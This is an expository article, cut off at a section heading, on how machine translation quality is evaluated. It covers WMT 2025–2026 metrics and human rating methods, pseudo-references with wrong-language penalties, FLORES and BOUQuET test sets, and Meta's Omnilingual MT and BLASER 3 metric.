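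Sentinel-cand is a control that scores a translation without using the source or a reference. It should do badly, yet it did better than CometKiwi on both measures and slightly better than GPT-4.1 on single segments. The GPT-4.1 result may be partly because language models tend to give round scores, which produce many ties. Still, Sentinel-cand got 49% of comparisons right and the best metric got only 56%, so none of them reliably shows which of two translations of a paragraph is better.

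The trained metrics did poorly partly because some systems had been optimised for them. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that might have been tuned to a metric, COMET-22's SPA rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while those of chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. COMET-22 was still slightly behind chrF. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

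References helped when they were good. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which annotators had ranked the human translation alone at the top with three in which they had ranked it much lower. On the three pairs with poorer references, chrF's SPA was 0.15 lower than on the other five, and COMET-22's was 0.04 lower. Some small language models, which used no reference, scored up to 0.20 higher on those three pairs. The languages may account for some of this, because the pairs with poorer references had Russian, Chinese and German as targets, which small models probably know better than Icelandic or Estonian.

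Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect disastrous translations, defined as those an annotator had scored below 10. They used F1, which combines the share of disastrous translations that were flagged with the share of flagged translations that were disastrous. For Serbian, F1 was 86% for a second human annotator, 74% for GPT-4.1 and 42% for COMET-22. For Estonian, the second annotator reached only 24%, about the same as GPT-4.1. In other tests, which researchers had designed to expose weaknesses, metrics sometimes overrated fluent text with an unrelated meaning, and their scores agreed poorly with human scores on low-resource languages.

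Developers of metrics for such languages may have no test data. Garland and Berger wanted to cover Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct, and damaged the rest by adding or removing random words, changing punctuation or inserting bits of the source. They admit that this is not as good as real data. A metric could do well on this test by detecting garbled passages, even if it couldn't detect a fluent mistranslation.

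Readers of research papers also need to know how large a difference in scores must be to matter. In the 2025 data, a gap of 0.87 BLEU points between two systems had an 80% chance of being statistically significant, meaning that the same system would probably get the higher BLEU score on similar texts. A gap of 3.0 points was needed for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly.

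In 2025, most of the language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were much worse than BLEU at ranking systems. Smaller judges have improved since then. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, in *CompactQE*, prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters to produce a score, a list of errors and a corrected translation together, and found that they ranked systems better than traditional neural metrics did. WMT's 2026 metrics task seems to have found something similar, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites its findings with the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". Open models are useful to evaluators who can't send confidential texts to a company, and to anyone who wants to repeat a test later, because a company can withdraw its own model.

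### Rating several translations at once

In ordinary ESA, annotators rate one translation at a time, so they must reread the source for each one and may miss an error that another version would have made obvious. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) puts several translations side by side. Annotators still mark errors and score each translation separately, but the scale now goes up in steps of 5 and has fuller descriptions. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means that a translation needs only light proofreading.

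They tested this in July 2026 on 97 English segments from WMT 2025, taken from news, social media and videos, each with nine machine translations and one human translation into Japanese. Professional translators rated the translations with one, two, three or four on the screen at a time. Each annotator rated all versions of a given document in the same layout, and two sets of annotators did the whole task. In the table, disagreement is the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation.

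| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement (points) | Errors marked per segment | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.1 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and gave the lowest disagreement. But annotators marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they rated one translation at a time, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough marking. Even the lowest disagreement, 17 points, is nearly as large as the 18.7-point gap between the best and worst systems' averages in the same layout.

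Showing translations together could also make the score of one depend on the others. Zouhar and colleagues found that a stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average, and that position on the screen made very little difference. They shuffled the order and combinations of translations, so these effects should mostly cancel out. According to WMT (2026), the 2026 metrics task uses contrastive ESA scores as its standard.

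### Do the systems translate better than people?

In all four layouts, the human translation scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb, a system built on an open 14-billion-parameter model. In the official 2025 results for the same language pair, the human translation had beaten both by more than 3 points. The new study included no fiction, used different annotators and gave them different instructions, and any of these differences could have changed the ranking. With three or four translations on screen, the human translation was less than 2 points behind Gemini. Zouhar and colleagues report no significance test for that gap, and with 97 segments it could easily be due to chance. The study is better evidence that the three are close in quality than that the machines are better.

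The evidence in favor of machine translation is stronger for some other languages. One researcher with translation experience checked WMT's Serbian results after finding that annotators had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher re-annotated 40 documents in nine versions, and Gemini's translation still had fewer errors and a higher score than the human one.

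In the Serbian check, the researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's and roughly 1% or less in GPT-4.1's. ESA has no mark for such passages, so a translator who takes risks can lose points for a failure but gets no separate credit for a success. When the researcher added these passages to the score and subtracted the errors, the human translation moved ahead of GPT-4.1, which had beaten it in the official results, but Gemini stayed first. Counting only errors therefore seems to have lowered the human translation's rank, although this is one person's judgment in one language.

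Human translations came first alone in five language pairs, which we wouldn't expect if ESA simply favoured machines. The quality of the human translations probably matters as much as the evaluation method. WMT buys its translations from agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues note that these aren't necessarily checked as carefully as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. In languages such as Russian and Chinese, people looking for errors rated the best systems above the translations WMT had bought, but this doesn't show that the systems would beat a translator with more time and a good editor.

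The method is least convincing for fiction, which got the highest scores of any kind of text in 2025. The scores may be high partly because the organisers had not selected the fiction for difficulty. But as Kocmi and colleagues point out, a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice or be dull to read. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2026 study of literary translation by Ferstler and others, which concluded that the AI versions were "fine" but readers still preferred the human ones.

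## The 2026 WMT evaluation: language pairs with no human reference

In 2025, WMT had human translations for nearly every language pair that people rated, but it relied on them less in 2026. WMT (2026) announced 23 language pairs, many without a human reference, and encouraged translators for the others to edit machine output instead of starting from the source. Ten pairs with English as the source ended up with no human reference. Their target languages included Belarusian, Armenian and Kazakh, but also Russian, Korean and Chinese.

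Human annotators still rated the systems, using contrastive ESA with three translations on screen at once. WMT planned to include every submitted system instead of using metrics to choose which ones annotators would see. To limit the cost, it sampled weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation went on. Each text came with instructions, for example on formality or on keeping a web page's formatting, and ignoring them counted as a translation error.

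WMT's annotators can't rate every later change to a system, so developers still need references for metrics such as chrF. When there is no human reference, an evaluator can use a machine translation instead, called a pseudo-reference.

### Building references from machine translations

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built pseudo-references for the ten pairs, and for six others that had human translations to compare them with. They worked in four steps:

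1. Seven models translated 3,277 documents. Two were closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five were smaller open ones. Most ran with several prompts, which could add an analysis of the source, example translations, or a description of the accompanying video or screenshot. This made 26 combinations of model and prompt, and about 80,000 candidate translations.
2. Three reference-free metrics (MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET) scored every candidate.
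3. A program selected one candidate per document. The first version ranked the candidates separately by MetricX and CometKiwi and took the one with the best average rank, after excluding any that had broken the document's formatting.
4. GPT-5.5 edited the selected translation.

In the fourth step, GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 99% of the documents, although the selected translations were supposed to be mostly correct already. Even when instructed to change only errors it had confirmed, it rewrote more than 98%. Kanojia and colleagues therefore limited editing to selections that were in the wrong language or among the worst 5% for their language pair by MetricX score. The final set included only 29 edited translations.

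### Fluent text in the wrong language

Kanojia and colleagues ran a language identifier, a program that guesses which language a text is in, on the documents the first selector chose. It flagged 154 of the 3,277.

| Target language | Documents | Flagged | Identified as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 198 | 63 | Ukrainian (50), Russian (13) |
| Kazakh | 198 | 54 | Russian (51), other (3) |
| Armenian | 198 | 14 | Russian (13), other (1) |
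| Indonesian | 198 | 9 | Malay, by mistake |
| All others | 2,485 | 14 | various |

The nine Indonesian texts really were Indonesian, so the corrected total is 145. That is under 5% of all documents, but more than a quarter of those for Kazakh and nearly a third of those for Belarusian. Of the 154 flagged documents, 127 were transcripts of spoken language.

The metrics missed the problem because their input doesn't include the name of the language the user asked for. Their networks treat similar meanings alike in any language, so an accurate Russian translation can score as well as an accurate Kazakh one. Russian has an advantage because the smaller models write it much better than Kazakh. According to Kanojia and colleagues, the affected languages all have a neighbour with far more training data. The two languages needn't be related or share an alphabet, since Kazakh is Turkic and Armenian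 has its own alphabet.

One document to be translated into Kazakh was a transcript of old film dialogue. The prompt explicitly asked for Kazakh, but the open model EuroLLM produced fluent Russian. On MetricX, where 0 is best and 25 is worst, the Russian scored 1.65 and the best Kazakh version, by Gemini, scored 2.58. The Russian also scored better on CometKiwi and xCOMET, so weighting the three metrics differently would not have ranked the Kazakh version higher.

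Comparing candidates with one another didn't solve the problem either. A second selector took the top three candidates and kept the one most similar to the other two. This left 87 flagged documents, since two Russian translations of the same text will resemble each other. Choosing the translation with the fewest error spans would also have been risky, because xCOMET marks few errors in fluent Russian. Of the selections that Kanojia and colleagues compared, the one with the fewest error spans had 131 flagged documents.

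### Subtracting points for the wrong language

The final selector used MetricX alone for its main score and added a penalty. For each candidate c, let M(c) be its MetricX error score, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that document's pool of candidates. The selector computes

F(c) = (m − M(c)) / s − λ × p(c)

and picks the candidate with the highest F. The first term measures how far the candidate is above the average of its pool. In the second, p(c) is the language identifier's confidence, from 0 to 1, if it thinks the candidate is in the wrong language, and 0 otherwise. Kanojia and colleagues set λ to 3. If several candidates are within 0.10 of the best, the selector prefers the one in which xCOMET marks the fewest critical errors.

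For the film dialogue, m was 8.42 and s was 8.21, so the Russian translation started with a score of 0.82 and the Kazakh one with 0.71. The identifier classified the first as Russian with full confidence, so the penalty lowered its score to −2.18 and the Kazakh translation was selected. A λ of 0.5 would have been enough to change the selection. With no penalty, the new selector left 162 documents flagged across the whole set. That number fell to 18 with λ at 0.5, 5 with λ at 2, and 0 with λ at 3.

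MetricX scored part of this improvement as a loss. For spoken documents, where most of the wrong-language text had been, the average error score rose from 1.94 with the first selector to 1.99. A developer who looked only at that score would have concluded that replacing Russian with Kazakh had made the translations worse.

The penalty also depends on the identifier being right. When it labels a correct Indonesian translation as Malay, the translation can lose up to 3 points, easily enough for a worse one to win. The final count of zero flagged Indonesian documents therefore doesn't mean the Indonesian got better. The same identifier applied the penalty and did the final count, so it would miss any wrong-language text that it mislabels as the target language. If the identifier didn't cover a language, it would label every correct translation as something else, and the selector would favour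 the ones it labelled with the least confidence. This matters more for projects that cover hundreds of smaller languages.

### How the references compared with human judgment

Kanojia and colleagues had to choose their metric before the 2026 human scores existed, so they tested all three on WMT's 2025 ratings for seven language pairs. Given two translations of the same passage, MetricX agreed with human ratings about which was better 58.3% of the time, CometKiwi 56.6% and xCOMET 55.9%, where guessing would give 50%. MetricX was clearly the best at ranking whole systems, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 compared with 0.17 and 0.12 for the other two, so the final selector relied on it. None of the seven pairs had Belarusian, Kazakh or Armenian as the target.

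Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human ratings. In a separate test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten annotators rated translations between Chinese and English, and on average they agreed with the standard on only 54.7% of pairs. The standard was an average of the annotators' own scores after experts revised them, which should have made agreement easier. But even if the metrics are about as good as a typical annotator, a selector that relies on them will often choose the worse of two translations.

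The organisers presented their findings, subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", at the conference in Budapest, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Kanojia and colleagues used the released human scores to check their references.

The pseudo-references worked well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues scored each system with chrF and compared the resulting order with the order from human ratings. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation made from scratch, tau across 30 systems was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with the human translation. Those segments all come from the six language pairs that had a human reference, so the same comparison can't be made for the ten pairs that needed pseudo-references. Tau over all sixteen pairs was 0.63. It is also unknown whether the result would hold for a neural metric.

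The references were less successful as translations. Kanojia and colleagues had entered them in the main task as an ordinary system, so annotators rated them too. Averaged over segments, they scored 75.8 out of 100 and came thirteenth of 44. Averaged within each document first, they scored 67.4 and came twentieth. The second method gave more weight to spoken transcripts, where the references were weakest. Each transcript counted as one segment, while a software document could have 37, so transcripts made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Averaging by document also moved post-edited human translation from eighth place to second, while human translation from scratch came first either way.

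Most of the shortfall came from selecting the wrong model's translation. The references were within about 2 points of the six strongest systems on segments where the selector had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind them where it had kept one by an open model. The second group of documents was no harder, since Gemini's own entry scored 82.5 on it and 82.8 on the first.

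| Model | Average MetricX error, all candidates (lower is better) | Human score of selected translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT1.5 | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya-Expanse | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

MetricX ranked TranslateGemma best of the seven models, and the selector used it most often, but annotators gave its selected translations only 54.1. The low score may be partly because TranslateGemma and HY-MT1.5 received only the text to translate, without WMT's instructions. Annotators took those instructions into account and judged spoken texts against the original video, whereas MetricX had only the source text and the translation. The missing instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the other open models received them and still scored in the sixties.

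The language penalty also helped here. For Armenian and Kazakh, it ruled out so many candidates from open models that the selector kept mostly candidates from GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and the references for those languages were only 1.2 and 3.1 points behind the six strongest systems. For Korean and Japanese, where the first selector had made few or no language errors, the gaps were 11.1 and 9.5 points. The Belarusian references were still 9 points behind, even though 83% of the rated segments came from the two closed models.

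### Circularity and self-preference

GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the pseudo-references, but people ranked it eighth. It had written 23% of those references. Suppose two equally good systems both score 60 against references from other sources, but one scores 80 against references it wrote itself because it tends to choose the same words again. If it wrote 23% of the references, its average is 64.6, which is 4.6 points higher than the other system's.

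This is circular, because a model being tested helped write the references it is tested against. Kanojia and colleagues published the origin of each reference, so anyone could check how much this helped GPT-5.5 by leaving out the ones it wrote. The metrics introduce a second circularity. If a reference-free metric overrates a certain kind of translation, it will select references of that kind, and a related metric that later scores systems against them may reward the same fault. Kanojia and colleagues hoped to reduce this risk by relying on MetricX, because they expected most people using the references to score systems with COMET-family metrics.

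A language model might have selected better references. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results from the 2026 metrics task, averaged over eight language pairs. The measure combines agreement on whole systems with agreement on how much better one translation of a passage is than another. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, chrF 0.746, COMET-22 0.736, xCOMET 0.681 and CometKiwi 0.575. As in 2025, chrF, which counts shared characters, did better than several trained metrics.

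But language models may favour their own translations. Kanojia and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models rate their own output above equally good output from others, a bias called self-preference. It could arise simply because a model applies the same standard of natural phrasing when it writes and when it scores.

Self-preference is hard to tell from real quality in Tencent's *Hy-MT3* evaluation. Its main score averages the ratings of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model. When the competing models could reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first on this score, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge instead, it came fourth, although less than a point separated the top four. On the WMT 2026 texts alone, it came first with the original judges and a very close second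 with GPT-OSS-120B. These results are consistent with mild self-preference, but DeepSeek's model clearly translated well by either measure.

Using a judge from another company doesn't help if it knows the language badly. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, describe how Cohere trained its WMT entry partly by having it produce translations and rewarding those that a language model scored highly. Some qualities improved, especially adequacy, but translation into a few low-resource languages got worse, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. They added another round of training to repair the damage. (Tom Kocmi, the lead author, also organises the WMT task, which the paper discloses.)

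Other entrants used judges to choose their final output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that generated several candidates for each text and chose between them by a round-robin vote. People rated this system among the strongest in the pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, so the method seems to have worked. A language-model judge that shared the voters' preferences could still overstate how well it worked.

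### Why FACET ranked human translation low

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors in three separate passes. The first pass checked accuracy, using the source and the translation. The second checked fluency, using only a segment of the translation so that questions of meaning couldn't interfere. The third used the whole translated document to check whether names and terms stayed consistent. Each error received a severity from 1 to 4, and a segment's score was the negative of the sum of its severities. The third pass was meant to catch problems like the app name that Microsoft's system had translated in several ways in 2018. It changed about a tenth of the segment scores but did not change the systems' ranking.

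FACET gave human translations made from scratch an average rank of 13.3, and post-edited ones, where a person had corrected machine output, an average of 1.3. These averages come from mostly different language pairs. Only Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese had both kinds of translation, and in both pairs the post-edited version ranked first and the one made from scratch ranked fifteenth.

Kim and colleagues suggested two explanations before the human scores were available. Editing may produce a more polished text than a first draft, or GPT-4.1 mini may score translations more leniently when they follow the structure of the source, as edited machine output tends to. The human scores that Kanojia and colleagues analysed support the second explanation, because people ranked translation from scratch first, above post-edited translation. Those scores cover different language pairs, so this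 isn't a direct test. But raters in the 2018 parity dispute may also have favoured literal translations when they could see the source, and a language model may have the same bias.

FACET also ranked GPT-5.5 above Gemini 3.1 Pro, with average ranks of 4.6 and 10.5, while people scored Gemini 2 to 3 points higher on the segments Kanojia and colleagues compared. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.5 both come from OpenAI, so a preference for familiar phrasing may have contributed. A general preference for OpenAI's models can't explain the ranking, because FACET put the company's two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, in the lower half for most languages.

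GPT-OSS-120B came first in one language, Ladin, although its average rank was 18.4. WMT had added Ladin and Ligurian, two regional languages of northern Italy, and Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland. FACET ranked the human translation 15th for Ladin, 20th for Ligurian and 11th for Northern Sámi. WMT's partners for the translations and ratings included a Ladin cultural institute and the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage, so it would be surprising if so many systems wrote better Ladin and Ligurian than the human translators. GPT-4.1 mini may instead be too weak in these languages to score good writing correctly. For example, it might mark correct Ladin as faulty Italian and fail to penalise a translation that is too close to Italian.

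Other automatic evaluations left out these three languages. Kanojia and colleagues built no pseudo-references for them, and Tencent excluded them when it tested Hy-MT3 on the WMT 2026 texts. The human scores that count against FACET's ranking for other language pairs don't cover them either. To find out whether GPT-OSS-120B writes good Ladin, an evaluator would have to ask Ladin speakers.

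## Omnilingual MT: measuring translation in 1,600 languages

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no test set and no cultural institute to supply WMT with translators and raters, so a developer who wants to translate them has to build the test as well as the system. Meta has tried this twice. No Language Left Behind (NLLB), released in 2022, covered 200 languages. Its successor, which Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues presented in *Omnilingual MT* (2026), covers more than 1,600. They report that it understands over 400 languages "sufficiently well" and can write about 1,200 at better than a trivial level. People rated translations involving only 119 languages, so most of the evidence comes from automatic metrics.

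### FLORES-200 and its critics

Meta tested NLLB on FLORES-200, a set of 3,001 English sentences from 842 web articles, with professional translations into all the other languages (*No Language Left Behind*, 2022). The English came from news, travel guides and children's books on Wikipedia's sister sites. For an earlier version with 101 languages, reviewers scored a fifth of each translation from 0 to 100 and accepted the language if it scored 90 or above (*Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, 2024). All 101 languages passed, though translators had to redo 45 of them (*The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, 2021).

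Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, had native speakers check the first 50 sentences in four languages. The researchers couldn't find a definition of the original quality score, so they used two of their own. One gives each sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 for minor errors, 1 for major errors and 0 for critical ones, and expresses the total as a percentage of the maximum. The other deducts points for each error and divides by the number of words.

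| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Score by sentence | Score by word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 76 | 83 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 70 | 94 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 64 | 86 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 40 | 71 |

Asante Twi passes at 90 under one formula but not the other, while Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, fails under both. In one English sentence, police ask protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up. The Jinghpaw translation changes the meaning, so that someone tells people to move sideways and to "organize the houses that blocked the way". Each language had only one checker, so some of the other errors may be matters of taste.

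Some of the English was also hard to translate well. Jinghpaw has no settled word for a pit stop in motor racing. It also has none for spring, since its speakers live in a climate without four seasons. Even the Japanese checker didn't know the term "co-driver".

A system can do well on such a test and still be of little use for other texts. Taguchi and colleagues tested two NLLB models on translation from Jinghpaw to English. The larger one scored 14.0 BLEU on FLORES but 2.3 on recorded folktales and local history. After they trained it on other recordings from the same collection, it scored 13.0 on the recordings and 5.5 on FLORES, partly because the new training text resembled the recordings and not FLORES. Before this extra training, the model had also scored 16.7 on a small set of textbook dialogues, so it didn't do badly on everything outside FLORES.

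In another experiment, Omnilingual MT copied only the names from each English sentence, added 50 filler words to avoid BLEU's penalty for short outputs, and got an average BLEU of 0.29 in languages with Latin-based alphabets. With that much filler, the score must be out of 100, so it is close to zero. The filler lowers the score, so the test doesn't show how much a real system gains from copying names.

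### BOUQuET: new text in other languages

*BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set meant to avoid these problems. Linguists wrote it from scratch in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, with Egyptian Arabic added later. They wrote short paragraphs of eight kinds, including fiction, conversation, social media posts and instructions, and translated them into English. Each paragraph comes with notes on its context, because a translator who sees only the English "you" can't tell whether it means one person or several, a man or a woman, a friend or a customer.

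Translators can start from whichever of these languages they know best. Andrews and colleagues point out that it is much easier to find people who speak Guarani and Spanish than people who speak Guarani and English. By March 2026 BOUQuET was available in 275 languages from 56 families, counting a language with two scripts twice, as Meta does. Volunteers had translated 18 of these and companies the rest. French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish were the most useful languages to translate from. Companies that worked only from English delivered worse translations at higher cost, and failed to deliver many others.

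BOUQuET is a better test than FLORES of how a system handles everyday writing. No model could have seen the text before Meta published it, though later models may well have. Its references are still commissioned translations, so better source text doesn't prevent another case like Jinghpaw.

### The Gospel of John

For most of the 1,600 languages, the only usable test text was the Bible. It exists in more languages than any other book, and its numbered verses make it easy to match passages across translations. Alastruey and colleagues trained their system on other books of the Bible and tested it on the Gospel of John in about 1,560 languages. They chose John because the Gospels are the Bible's most widely translated books and John differs most from the other three. Even so, about 30% of its verses closely resemble verses elsewhere in the Bible.

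A good score on John therefore shows that a system can translate religious narrative, often in old-fashioned language, after training on similar text. It is weak evidence that the system can translate a text message or a clinic leaflet. The researchers also accept that models have probably seen the whole Bible in training. This is a particular problem for translation into English, because a model that recognises a verse from two names and a number could write out the familiar English version without understanding the rest of the sentence.

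The BOUQuET results give some idea of how much this matters. The table compares the average chrF++ scores of OMT-LLaMA, the new system's main version, and Gemma 3, a general-purpose open model from Google. The rows group languages by how many translated sentences Meta had for each.

| Translated sentences available | Languages in Bible test | Languages in BOUQuET | Into English: OMT-LLaMA | Into English: Gemma 3 | From English: OMT-LLaMA | From English: Gemma 3 |
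|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 25 | 23 | 65.1 | 65.3 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| 1 to 50 million | 71 | 72 | 53.5 | 51.3 | 45.8 | 40.9 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 172 | 79 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 1,289 | 48 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 14.8 |
| Under 1,000 | 4 | 53 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 12.6 | 11.6 |

More than four fifths of the languages in the Bible test are in the fourth row. On John, OMT-LLaMA translated about two thirds of all the languages into English better than any outside model did. On BOUQuET's new text, OMT-LLaMA leads Gemma 3 by 0.2 points in the fourth row.

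It does better in the other direction, with a lead of 4 points. But the old NLLB model scored 17.5 on chrF++ for this group, only 1.3 points behind, even though the researchers had it write the closest language it supported when it didn't support the target language. Either the new system's output in these languages is still poor or chrF++ doesn't capture the improvement, and only people who read the languages can tell which.

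### Asking people: XSTS and XSTS+R+P

Meta's raters use a scale called XSTS, which runs from 1 to 5 and measures how far the source and the translation mean the same thing. For the new system, Alastruey and colleagues extended it to cover register (R), meaning the style that suits a situation, and consistency within a paragraph (P). Their guidelines define the points roughly as follows:

- 1: the texts share very little, or the translation is unreadable or partly untranslated.
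- 2: some details match, but something important is wrong or missing. "Flight from London" for "Flight to London" gets a 2. So does a formal "How are you, sir?" for "What's up, dude?"
- 3: only unimportant details differ, as when "Table for 3 adults" becomes "Table for 3".
- 4: the translation is a close paraphrase.
- 5: meaning, tone and style all match.

Raters ignore grammatical errors that don't affect their understanding. For the bridge notice, "closed to trucks until Sunday" would get a 2, while the clumsy version with the right day could get a 4 or 5. The scale thus measures adequacy and appropriate style, and largely leaves out fluency. It is also simpler than MQM, which requires raters who can classify errors. Such raters are hard to find in most of these languages.

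Three people rate each sentence, and its score is the median rating. A paragraph's score is the harmonic mean of its sentences' scores, which gives extra weight to low scores. For example, sentences with scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1.

In a comparison covering 14 directions (each from one source language to one target language), raters agreed with each other more when they used the new scale. Average agreement was 0.80, against 0.57 for plain XSTS and 0.44 for a simplified version of MQM, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of this may come from Meta's quality control. Its staff looked for sentences on which raters were two or more points apart, and returned a batch to its supplier if such sentences made up much more than 3% of it.

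The resulting collection, Met-BOUQuET, has ratings for 161 translation directions, 118 of them without English. The first round of rating covered 104 directions, with translations chosen from 31 systems to include good and bad ones. The second compared a version of the new system with the strongest of five open models in 57 directions.

| Direction | Number | New system | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|
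| Between higher-resource languages | 16 | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| Higher- to low-resource | 18 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low- to higher-resource | 15 | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Between low-resource languages | 8 | 2.96 | 2.66 |
| All | 57 | 3.38 | 2.67 |

This is the best evidence for the new system. Raters' scores improved greatly, from 1.61 to 2.99, in the same kind of translation where chrF++ showed a modest gain. The new system scored higher in 44 of the 57 directions and was never more than 0.3 points behind.

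The averages leave out the worst cases, however. Meta stopped annotating and excluded several other directions after more than 80% of the first batch of ratings were 1s for both systems. This avoided paying people to rate thousands more meaningless sentences, but it means that 3.38 is an average over directions that had passed a first check. If six of the excluded directions had stayed in, with averages of 1.3, the overall average would have been about 3.2. Even among the 57 directions that remained, both systems got mostly 1s from Hausa to Central Kanuri, from Spanish to Tzotzil and from Purepecha to Spanish.

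### BLASER 3: from sentence embeddings to a score

People can't rate every version of a system in every language, so Meta also built a reference-free metric, BLASER 3. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder called OmniSONAR, which covers about 1,600 languages, turns the source and the translation into two lists of 1,024 numbers, known as sentence embeddings, much as COMET's encoder does.
2. A program compares the two lists position by position. It computes the size of the difference between each pair of numbers, and their product. With the two original lists, this makes 4,096 numbers.
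3. A small network reduces these to 256.
4. A final step turns the 256 numbers into a score from 0 to 1. There is a separate final step for each rating method, such as MQM or XSTS+R+P, so the network can learn from all of them.

If the lists had only three numbers, a source might be represented as (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) and its translation as (0.8, 0.1, −0.3). The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.7. If the network has learned from rated examples that a mismatch in the third position usually goes with a low rating, it will give this translation a low score. The positions in real embeddings are harder to interpret.

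The encoder stays fixed while the small network learns from 1.6 million human-rated examples in 204 translation directions. To broaden the training data, the researchers had five systems translate 2 million sentences, scored the translations with Google's MetricX-24 using a human reference, and then trained BLASER 3 to predict those scores without the reference. BLASER 3 therefore learned partly to reproduce MetricX-24's scores, including its errors.

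The researchers computed the rank correlation (Spearman's) between each metric and the human ratings separately for each of 77 directions, and took the average.

| Metric | Into English | From English | Without English | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLASER 3 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| MetricX-24 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| xCOMET | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

BLASER 3 had an advantage, because its training data included other BOUQuET paragraphs that people had rated on the same scale in the same 77 directions. It is no better than MetricX at scoring translations from English into other languages, which is where developers most need help. Alastruey and colleagues suggest that the encoder handles source sentences well but has more trouble with translations because they contain errors.

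In a wider comparison, Omnilingual MT grouped 144 translation directions by resources, this time counting only languages with at least 50 million translated sentences as high-resource. BLASER 3 was the best metric in every group, but its correlation fell from 0.619 between high-resource languages to 0.489 between the others. From high- to lower-resource languages, it was 0.470. Part of the drop came from the translations being scored rather than from how well the metric handles the languages. From English to Plains Cree, for example, so few translations were good that there was little difference in quality for any metric to rank.

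The metrics also gave translations too high a score when a single wrong word changed the meaning. For example, a Swedish sentence says that one of the cucumbers grew bigger, but a system wrote "tomatoes" instead of "cucumbers". This translation should get a 2 under the guidelines, but the metrics scored it higher because nearly everything else was right.

### Correcting for the wrong language

BLASER 3 can also give a good score to an accurate translation into the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues subtracted a penalty for this. Meta's team instead ran a language identifier, GlotLID, on each translation and multiplied the metric's score by GlotLID's confidence that the text was in the requested language, so a score of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.02 becomes 0.016.

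This raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.474 to 0.523 for BLASER 3, and from 0.370 to 0.419 for MetricX without a reference. Metrics that use a reference gained less, and chrF++'s correlation fell slightly, probably because text in the wrong language already shares few words with the reference.

Multiplying the quality score by GlotLID's confidence can rank a weaker translation above a better one. If GlotLID is 60% sure of a correct translation worth 0.7, the result is 0.42, while a weaker translation worth 0.5, with 90% confidence, gets 0.45. This will happen most often in the languages that depend most on automatic scores, because GlotLID is less reliable for low-resource languages, as the researchers found when they used it to filter training data. Multiplying also did little for Egyptian Arabic, where the metrics still failed to penalise Modern Standard Arabic, as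 at WMT 2025.

### What "understands" and "generates" mean

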